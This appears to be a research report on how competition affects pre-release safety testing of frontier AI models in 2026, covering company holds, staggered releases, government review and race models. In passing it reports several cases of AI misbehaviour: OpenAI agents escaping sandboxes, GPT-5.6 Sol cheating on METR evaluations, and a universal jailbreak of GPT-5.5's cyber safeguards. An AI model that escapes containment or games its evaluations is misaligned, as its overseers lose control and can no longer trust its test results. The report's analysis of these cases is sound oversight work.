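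Outside researchers welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed it, but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

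OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad test result, despite pressure from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. Google did almost the reverse with Bard, which it launched under pressure from a rival despite its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can act on a bad test result in a competitive market, but not how long it spent on the tests.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

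On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

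Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until it could improve its filters against misuse. This pause is more relevant to testing because it applies to models that Anthropic might otherwise have sold. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable AI.

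Competitors had not stopped launching models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. Anthropic had also just gone public, so it had new investors who might object to a delay. The company had given up its written promise to pause in February, but it held back anyway nine months later. A company can evidently pause without a written promise, but without one, outsiders can't predict the next pause.

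### Were the holds a response to incidents?

OpenAI paused training twice, each time after its own agents escaped, and the second pause came within days of the second escape. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its statement it named that incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

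A company that stops after an accident may be reacting to a danger it can no longer ignore. In the testing model, an incident raises D, the expected cost of faults, which justifies a longer wait. The two training pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop because of a warning alone.

The other holds are better evidence. OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model might be able to do, and Astra had no part in the July attack. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, before any customer could use it. Anthropic says no incident prompted its training delay. Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic had become more cautious in a year when AI agents attacked real companies. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

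None of these holds followed a rival's surprise launch. They are evidence that a company can wait despite steady competition, but they can't show whether it would have waited if a much stronger rival model had appeared the week before. Both companies were also among the leaders, and the "Researcher's Dilemma" predicts leaders will wait longest.

### How much did the holds cost?

A company that pauses training can still sell the models it already has. Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the two weeks when it paused reinforcement learning on its next models. A few days after the September escape, OpenAI added two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card for Astra. On 29 September, during the second pause, it added "dots", agents that run on the existing Astra model.

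Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI lost whatever sales the update would have brought. But its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. In the testing model, having such a recent product keeps c, the daily cost of delay, low. That cost would be much higher for a company whose best product was a year old.

OpenAI said that the security work itself had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These costs continue after a pause ends, so a company can give up more than the length of a short pause suggests.

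The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is less than half a day for each week of delay in pretraining, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

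The same model gave much larger effects for Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. If the company kept it throughout the rapid progress that the group expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The waiting period applies to each new AI model, whereas a delay in pretraining happens once. These forecasts are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development.

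Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, which is of the delay to dangerous AI, not the loss to Anthropic. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept going, a six-week delay could lose it almost half of that lead while barely changing when the first dangerous system appears. But the size of the loss is hard to check. Anthropic hasn't published its earlier training schedule, and a company might also delay pretraining because its data or computers aren't ready.

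The people making these decisions also have non-commercial reasons to move quickly. Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. He also warned that no developer could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. A company that accepts both arguments may prefer short pauses to long ones even when its business could withstand a longer wait.

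### Did the holds lengthen testing?

A delay in training and a longer testing window are different things, and the 2026 holds include both.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Extra testing before a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring of research | No direct evidence |
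| OpenAI, August | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Probably less than 27 days | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Training | 11 days | Second sandbox escape | No direct evidence |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor results in safety tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Risk of misuse | Possible |
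| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | No, the model doesn't exist yet |

A training delay can even shorten testing later on. Suppose a company starts pretraining six weeks late but keeps its original launch date. It then has to cut 42 days from the schedule, which is longer than any of METR's published testing windows. If training can't go faster, the testers will lose much of their time. Anthropic has not said it will keep to an earlier launch date, so this is only a risk.

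However, a pause that improves security can make longer testing safer. OpenAI's agents escaped from environments built to contain them, so each extra day of testing a powerful model can carry a risk. The testing model described earlier does not include this risk. If testing in a weak sandbox adds an expected cost of $2 million a day, the best testing time for a company that fears a rival falls from 32 days to 28. Once the company has repaired the sandbox, the best testing time returns to 32 days.

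## Do staggered releases reduce racing?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model only to selected partners. OpenAI released a model of similar strength to the public 16 days later. Anthropic's restriction didn't slow OpenAI down, but there is no good evidence that it sped it up. That summer, the US government got both companies to limit access to their newest models. The limits gave the companies more time for testing, though it is hard to tell how much testing they added.

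### How a limited release changes the incentives

Staggered release became well known with GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full-size model.

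OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it had little to lose by waiting. A company that does sell its models can lose less by waiting if it starts with a limited release, because it can publish its scores, claim the lead and charge its first users while testing continues. In the testing model described earlier, a company tests for 32 days if it fears a rival. If a limited release halves both its daily cost of delay (from 2 to 1) and its loss from coming second (from 400 to 200), its best testing time before the general release rises to 39 days, the same as for a company with no rival.

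But the announcement also shows rivals what is possible, and whichever company releases widely first still gets the open market. If rivals speed up and the chance that one of them launches on a given day doubles to 1%, the best testing time falls back to about 35 days.

The rivals' own testing may suffer more. Suppose a rival has lost no customers yet, but sees a 2% chance each day that the restricted model will go on general sale, in which case the rival would lose 400. Its best testing time is about 27 days (using the exact probability, because the earlier approximation is poor here). It would test for 25 days after a full launch that took its customers, so the limited release puts it under nearly as much pressure. If it thought the daily chance was only 0.5%, it would test for 33 days. The effect on rivals therefore depends heavily on when they expect the limited stage to end.

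### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders fix those flaws before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

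Anthropic could still claim the lead while restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it had not put on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It may have earned little from the model at first, because it promised up to $100 million in free use. But the restriction doesn't seem to have hurt its standing with investors. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached as much as $1 trillion on some secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies. Anthropic had also just announced a larger deal with Amazon for money and computing power, so the valuation is only weak evidence that holding back the model did it little harm.

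Some competitors had access to Mythos Preview despite the restriction. Google was a launch partner, and so was Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Both could use the model for defensive security work and so learn more about it than they could from a model card.

Outside testing continued during the limited stage. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, of an industrial site.

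The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of the model, which completed both simulations. Anthropic could therefore learn about the more dangerous version while few people were using it. Neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended network, because the simulations had no defenders to notice the attack.

### How close was GPT-5.5?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

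The British institute found that GPT-5.5 could also complete the 32-step attack. Axios reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a week earlier, reports 1 in 10. Either score is too close to Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 to show that the models differ in ability. If two models each had a 25% chance of success per attempt, their scores over 10 attempts would still differ by at least one success about four times out of five.

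GPT-5.5 did at least as well on shorter hacking tasks. It solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five tries, the institute's highest result for any model. It succeeded on 66.7% of single tries, compared with the 73% the institute had reported for Mythos Preview, but the margin of error was about 16 percentage points.

OpenAI caught up less quickly than the 16 days between the announcements suggest. Anthropic's newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger than the one in this comparison, and Anthropic must have finished the original some time before announcing it. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had safeguards against hacking requests, so attackers could not just sign up and use its full abilities. Still, by the end of April, defenders who had counted on a six-month head start had much less reason to expect one.

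GPT-5.5 also illustrates the commercial risk of a limited release. Transformer judged it the best model available to the public at the time. Most customers who wanted Mythos Preview could not buy it and had GPT-5.5 as an alternative.

### Altman's criticism and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Sam Altman harshly criticized Anthropic's approach in the week he released a rival model. He told the podcast Core Memory that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted people. He compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100m".

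In early May, OpenAI likewise offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. They could use it to hunt for bugs and simulate attacks, but it still blocked requests to steal passwords or write malware. A person familiar with the model told Axios that it was roughly as capable as Mythos.

OpenAI had already described its programme for vetted defenders in February, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it had not simply copied the practice Altman mocked. It expanded the programme for GPT-5.5. The companies mainly disagreed about access for the general public. OpenAI released a version with strict safeguards, while Anthropic at first gave the public no access.

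Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that it developed its Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely. For the Mythos models themselves, the temporary stage has become a lasting restriction.

### Did Mythos Preview move GPT-5.5's date?

OpenAI seems to have already been planning an April launch for GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In late March, Altman told staff that the company expected to have a "very strong model", code-named Spud, in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Spud came out as GPT-5.5 about a month later.

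The memo also rules out the idea that OpenAI trained the model in response to Mythos Preview, since the company had reportedly finished pretraining by then. But "a few weeks" is vague enough that, if OpenAI had privately planned to launch in early May, Anthropic's announcement could have brought the date forward by a week or two. No one has produced such a plan, and no one involved has said the date moved.

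OpenAI may already have been hurrying before the announcement because it feared competition from Anthropic, which would be an anticipation effect. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was behind Anthropic in AI agents for business customers, and that it planned to close its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities.

The system card gives dates for only some of the testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days from 2 April, five days before Anthropic's announcement. It tested two near-final versions and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. Nearly 200 early-access partners also tried the model, but the card doesn't give the length of their access.

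The strongest reason to think that OpenAI launched too soon is a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards. Experts at the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that produced harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration problem.

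OpenAI says that other outside testers had also found serious jailbreaks and that the final safeguards blocked every one OpenAI had verified. Transformer objected that the public had only the company's word for this. It argued that no developer should grade "its own homework" when its model might help someone attack vital systems, though it did not call the model unsafe.

An outside evaluator therefore didn't finish an important test of the final model. If testing is judged by how many planned tests were completed, this is better evidence of inadequate testing than a short testing window would be. It is unclear why OpenAI didn't wait for the institute to try again. Pressure from Anthropic is a plausible reason, but OpenAI may have trusted its other tests. GPT-5.5 doesn't pass the second or fourth check.

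### Government pressure in the summer

The White House had been discussing a larger role in AI launches since the spring, and in June 2026 the government issued an executive order on pre-release testing. It also intervened directly in the release of particular models. The dates overlap:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Announces plans to widen Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations | |
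| 12 June | Withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 24 June | | Altman tells staff that GPT-5.6 will start with a limited preview |
| 26 June | May offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies again | Previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations |
| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 for everyone | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The companies did not yet have a settled procedure. The Information described "growing industry confusion" about the government's wish to review models before release. OpenAI said it was working with the White House on a process they could reuse for future models.

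### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos-level abilities soon after opening them to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

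The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). During the 19 days, Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

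Anthropic said that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards during this time and found them "extraordinarily strong", The Free Press Journal reported. The finding favours Anthropic, and this is the company's own account of it. The finding also makes it harder to tell what the withdrawal achieved. If the old safeguards were already so strong, the new ones may have reduced the danger only slightly, although they may have fixed the particular weakness that worried the government.

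The withdrawal was an unplanned interruption after a launch, so it doesn't show how a company behaves when it chooses to stagger a release. But it gave rivals a chance to win customers. Anthropic's customers had to use an older Claude model or switch to a rival model such as GPT-5.5, which was still on sale. There are no public figures for how many switched. OpenAI could have gained more by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but the government had asked it not to.

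### GPT-5.6's limited preview

The request to OpenAI came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". According to The Information, he thought cooperating was the quickest way to release the model widely, which he hoped to do a "couple of weeks later".

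About 20 organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its launch. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview, but that this kind of government process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

The general release followed 13 days later, close to Altman's estimate. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, he said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He didn't specify the changes, and he had an interest in praising officials who would have a say in his next launch.

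OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, reports that OpenAI tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier model. An automated search for universal jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. About 2,200 A100s could do that much work in 13 days, so OpenAI could in principle have done all of it during the preview.

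More likely, OpenAI did much of the work before the preview. It said when the preview began that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already called the safeguards OpenAI's "most robust yet", and the July card used the same words. The extra 13 days may have led to real improvements, but it isn't clear that the best-documented tests were run in that time.

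METR published its evaluation on the first day of the preview, so its results did not come from the extra time either. METR could have used more time, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the results were unreliable. When METR left out the attempts with cheating, its estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. A limited release could give an evaluator time to build tests that are harder to cheat on, but 13 days would probably be too short.

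Some people had been using the model for much longer than the preview lasted. One chief executive said he had tested it "for months". Another early user wrote that they had lost access to it for a time. If the government's list was the reason, the preview interrupted some customers' informal testing, though they were probably not looking for dangers.

Rivals kept launching models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 five days into the preview, so for the next eight days it had a newer model on general sale than OpenAI did. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's general release. Both companies were already trying to catch up with the leaders, and there is no evidence that either changed its release date because OpenAI had to wait.

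### When can staggering work?

A company that staggers a release when its rivals do not takes most of the risk. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI could sell its best model on the open market without competing against it. In late June, neither company could offer its newest model to everyone. A company has less to lose by testing for longer if it knows that its main rival must also wait.

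The government's measures nearly created this situation, but only for a few days and only for two companies. Axios mentions no similar restriction on the models from Meta and SpaceXAI. If customers see those models as good substitutes, restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic would shift customers to developers that may test less.

If a company announces a fixed date for moving from limited to general release, its rivals have a deadline to beat, as with the known launch date in the earlier example. A fixed date also puts pressure on the company's own testers, who may find a serious fault on the last day.

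Anthropic avoided this with Mythos Preview. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic said models of this kind needed stronger safeguards against hacking before general release. Its pause on general releases in November works the same way. Altman gave staff a rough date for GPT-5.6 but made it conditional on the preview going well.

A condition for wider release is only useful if the company can fail to meet it. Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and both critics and customers could press it to change its decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that the restricted access put them at a disadvantage.

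GPT-5.5 shows how a stricter condition could work. Nearly 200 partners were already using the model, which amounted to a limited release without the publicity. OpenAI could have limited access to them until the AI Security Institute had checked the repaired safeguards. The institute's experts had found the original jailbreak in six hours, so another attempt might have taken only days. Meanwhile, OpenAI could have published the model's scores and claimed most of the credit for it.

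Staggering also works only while nobody else offers the same abilities without restrictions. Two graduates copied GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it, before OpenAI had released the full model. Leading models are now far too expensive for two graduates to copy, but well-funded developers of open-weight models are not far behind. DeepSeek released V4 in the same week as GPT-5.5 and said V4 was three to six months behind the best models.

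If that estimate is right, a limited release can delay public access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos-level abilities was within that limit, lasting about two months before Fable 5 made them public with safeguards. A much longer limited release could still help Anthropic fix its own model, but by then attackers might have an open-weight model of similar strength, with safeguards they could remove.

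Theft can also shorten the limited-release stage. Transformer reported a leak involving Mythos in the week GPT-5.5 came out and doubted that Anthropic's security was good enough to protect such a model. A company that restricts a model for safety therefore has to guard it against theft throughout that stage, and each additional partner gives attackers more accounts to try to break into.

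## Would announcing launches in advance reduce racing?

Announcing a launch date in advance removes the surprise but gives rivals a date to beat. In theory, sharing information can raise or lower the risk, depending mainly on how much a small lead is worth. OpenAI announced its o3 model almost four months before releasing it, yet testers still complained of too little time. A legal minimum testing period looks more promising than a public launch date. Agreements between companies about when to release could break competition law.

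### When knowing your rival is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

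The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two teams are racing, with μ = 2 and e = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(1 + e), which here is half the team's capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.70. Subtracting safety from capability gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 0.70, so A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

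Now suppose each also knows the other's capability. A knows that B would score 1.4 with no precautions. To stay ahead of that score, A can set its safety level no higher than 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

But if B's capability were only 0.3, the same knowledge would make the race safe, because A could take every precaution and still win. Without it, A would again run a 25% risk. In general, the leading team's safety with that knowledge is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so openness helps when the teams are far apart and hurts when they are close.

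The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to average the risk of disaster over all possible pairs of teams.

| Two-team race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

An AI company has a fair idea of its own model's strength, so an announcement moves its rivals from the third column towards the fourth. This raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the last, where the teams care less about losing. More competitors can increase the risk in both columns. With five teams, the risks in the middle row rise to 33% and 45%.

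### When openness lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one important assumption. Their model has two states instead of any number of teams, but it keeps the same random capabilities, the same trade-off between safety and speed, and the same payoffs. The difference is that the higher score no longer guarantees victory. A state that leads by d wins with probability

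1 / (1 + exp(−m · d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck matters more, giving up safety does less to improve the chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. Openness then does less harm when rivals are close, and it still reassures a leader who is far ahead. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous only if m is above 6.

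The researchers illustrate the theory with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it also set off a race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

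Both models originally assumed that only the winner's safety matters, which is unrealistic for AI because the company that launches second still releases a product. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also counted the loser's precautions, the race became more dangerous regardless of what the two sides knew, because each side then got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

Neither model includes launch dates, but they suggest a distinction between competing on quality and competing to be first. A slightly better chatbot doesn't win the whole market, and the runner-up can still sell its own, so m and e are probably fairly low when companies compete on quality. When they compete to be first, launching one day earlier is enough to win. GPT-4o's launch a day before Google's event shows how a known date can prompt such a race. Telling rivals how strong a model is may therefore be safer than telling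 them when it will come out.

### Why companies announce early, bluff or stay silent

Companies choose their announcements partly for the effect on competitors. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, Ofek and Turut modelled an established company considering a new product while a rival might enter the same market. Each company has a private estimate of how well the product would sell, and the rival can draw conclusions from the established company's announcements.

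A company that forecasts demand poorly and would gain few customers by announcing early does best with "vaporware", announcing plans it may not intend to carry out to scare off the rival. A company that forecasts well but would also gain few customers does better with "suddenware", developing the product in silence so that the rival thinks the market is poor. "Trueware", an honest early announcement, suits a company that forecasts well and expects many customers to wait for its product.

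AI companies already know that chatbots sell, so silence is unlikely to persuade a rival to stay out of the market. Customers may also delay switching to a competitor if they expect a better model soon. Both points favour honest announcements. But a surprise launch also denies rivals a date to beat, and this theoretical model leaves out that reason for silence.

In an extension, the company's real plans can leak, and the rival may postpone its own development until it learns them, even though it risks being late. So advance information can sometimes slow a competitor down.

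### What did o3's early announcement achieve?

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The preview came with a call for outside safety testers, which brought in the Spanish team that tested o3-mini, so the announcement did lead to some testing.

OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it, but METR had only about three weeks to test it. Both METR and the Financial Times' sources described the time for testing as short, probably because OpenAI announced o3 long before it had a near-final version to give evaluators.

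The effect on rivals is unclear. They learned that a strong model was coming and roughly when, but there is no evidence that this made any of them hurry. OpenAI had planned to launch o3 soon after o3-mini, and a competitor that rushed to launch just before o3 on that schedule would have been about two months too early. Vague dates make it harder for rivals to time a launch just ahead of a new model, but they also give customers and testers less information.

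OpenAI announced o3 long before releasing it but still gave evaluators little time to test it, so advance public notice doesn't guarantee a long testing window. Testers might have had even less time without the announcement.

### Four ways to give notice

A company can announce its launch date publicly or tell only a government or an evaluator. Alternatively, all companies could face the same minimum testing period, or they could agree on when to release.

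Competition law affects these options differently. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification.

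| Design | Who learns what | How a rival could exploit it | Enforcement | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public date | Everyone learns the date | Launch just before it | Reputation | Low if each company decides alone |
| Confidential notice | A government or evaluator learns the date and can test the model | Use leaked information | Weak while it is voluntary | Low unless rivals get the information |
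| Minimum testing period | Everyone knows the rule but not the dates | Start the clock with an unfinished model | Fines or blocked releases, if the law allows them | Little if the law requires it |
| Agreed release windows | Companies learn roughly when others will launch | Launch outside the window | A contract that courts may not uphold | High |

Reputation only weakly holds a company to a public launch date, because the company can miss the date and cite safety, which is sometimes a good reason to delay. It can also announce an early date that it doesn't expect to meet, which might keep customers loyal or push rivals to hurry.

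Announcing a launch date alone raises little legal risk, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But companies that repeatedly respond to each other in public may appear to have an agreement. In September 2026, within days of several chief executives calling for slower AI development, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Defending against such an allegation costs money even if it fails.

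The executive order of June 2026 comes close to a system of confidential advance notice. It asks companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 14 to 90 days. A company that gave the full 30 days, or about 21 business days, would slightly exceed the 20 business days in the European code. But the order sets no minimum, and it explicitly isn't a licensing scheme.

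Rivals can't race to beat a launch date they don't know. However, an official or evaluator who deals with several companies learns how close the race is, which is the most dangerous information in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A leak of that information could therefore do more harm than one company publicly announcing its launch date.

The White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release and planned to share the details only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether one company gets an easier review than another. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the June order an important step but said the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026).

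**A minimum testing period** for every company is the only one of the four designs that directly limits how much testing a company can cut. In the earlier example, a company would test for only 8 days to launch before a rival's known date. If the law required 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, the company could not launch first and would have no reason to hurry. It would then test for 39 days, and the expected harm at release would fall from $449 million to $20 million.

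The rule would make less difference after a rival's launch. A company that would have tested for 25 days would now test for 28, which would reduce the remaining harm from $80 million to about $61 million. If a company already planned to test for more than 28 days, the rule would have no effect, or might give it an excuse to stop at 28.

A company could also start the notice period with an early checkpoint and keep changing the model, or call a major release a small update. The law would have to specify which version starts the period, which changes restart it, and how much access testers get.

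A legal requirement largely solves the competition-law problem because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy between competitors. Companies that agreed on a minimum among themselves would have less protection. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that a standard-setting organisation might handle safety concerns within existing law.

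If AI companies agreed to release models only on the first day of each quarter, they wouldn't have to fear a rival's launch between those dates, but each date would become a deadline.

In the testing example, a company with no rival normally tests for 39 days. If its model is ready for testing 20 days before a release date, waiting for the next date would cost another 91 days of sales, or $182 million. Releasing after 20 days of testing leaves an expected harm of $135 million, so the company doesn't wait. It would release with as few as 18 days of testing. A model ready slightly too late for that would be held until the next date and get more than three months of testing. If models are equally likely to be ready at any point in the quarter, the average harm is $20 million, the same as without release windows.

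The pressure to cut testing is worse if a rival will launch on the next release date and the company would lose another $400 million by coming second. The company would then release with as little as six days of testing. More frequent release dates would reduce the loss from missing one, but they would also give everyone less notice. A developer outside the agreement, such as DeepSeek, could still launch at any time.

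### Could companies legally agree on release dates?

An agreement on release windows looks much like an agreement to limit output. Felstead examines a similar proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and notifies the others, who then pause similar models. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement might be illegal whatever its purpose. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

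For such an agreement to work, companies would have to commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who broke it. Those steps would also make the agreement easier to prove in court.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts might make an exception for catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

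To reduce the antitrust risk, a company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which gives the department's view of a specific plan. Congress could also amend a law that protects joint research. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that this law limits damages and guarantees the rule of reason, but excludes agreements that restrict output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on an update.

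Most experts on the Chamber's panel opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI, but many wanted clearer guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. That is plausible for sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but much less so for launch dates, which directly determine when customers can buy a product.

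### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

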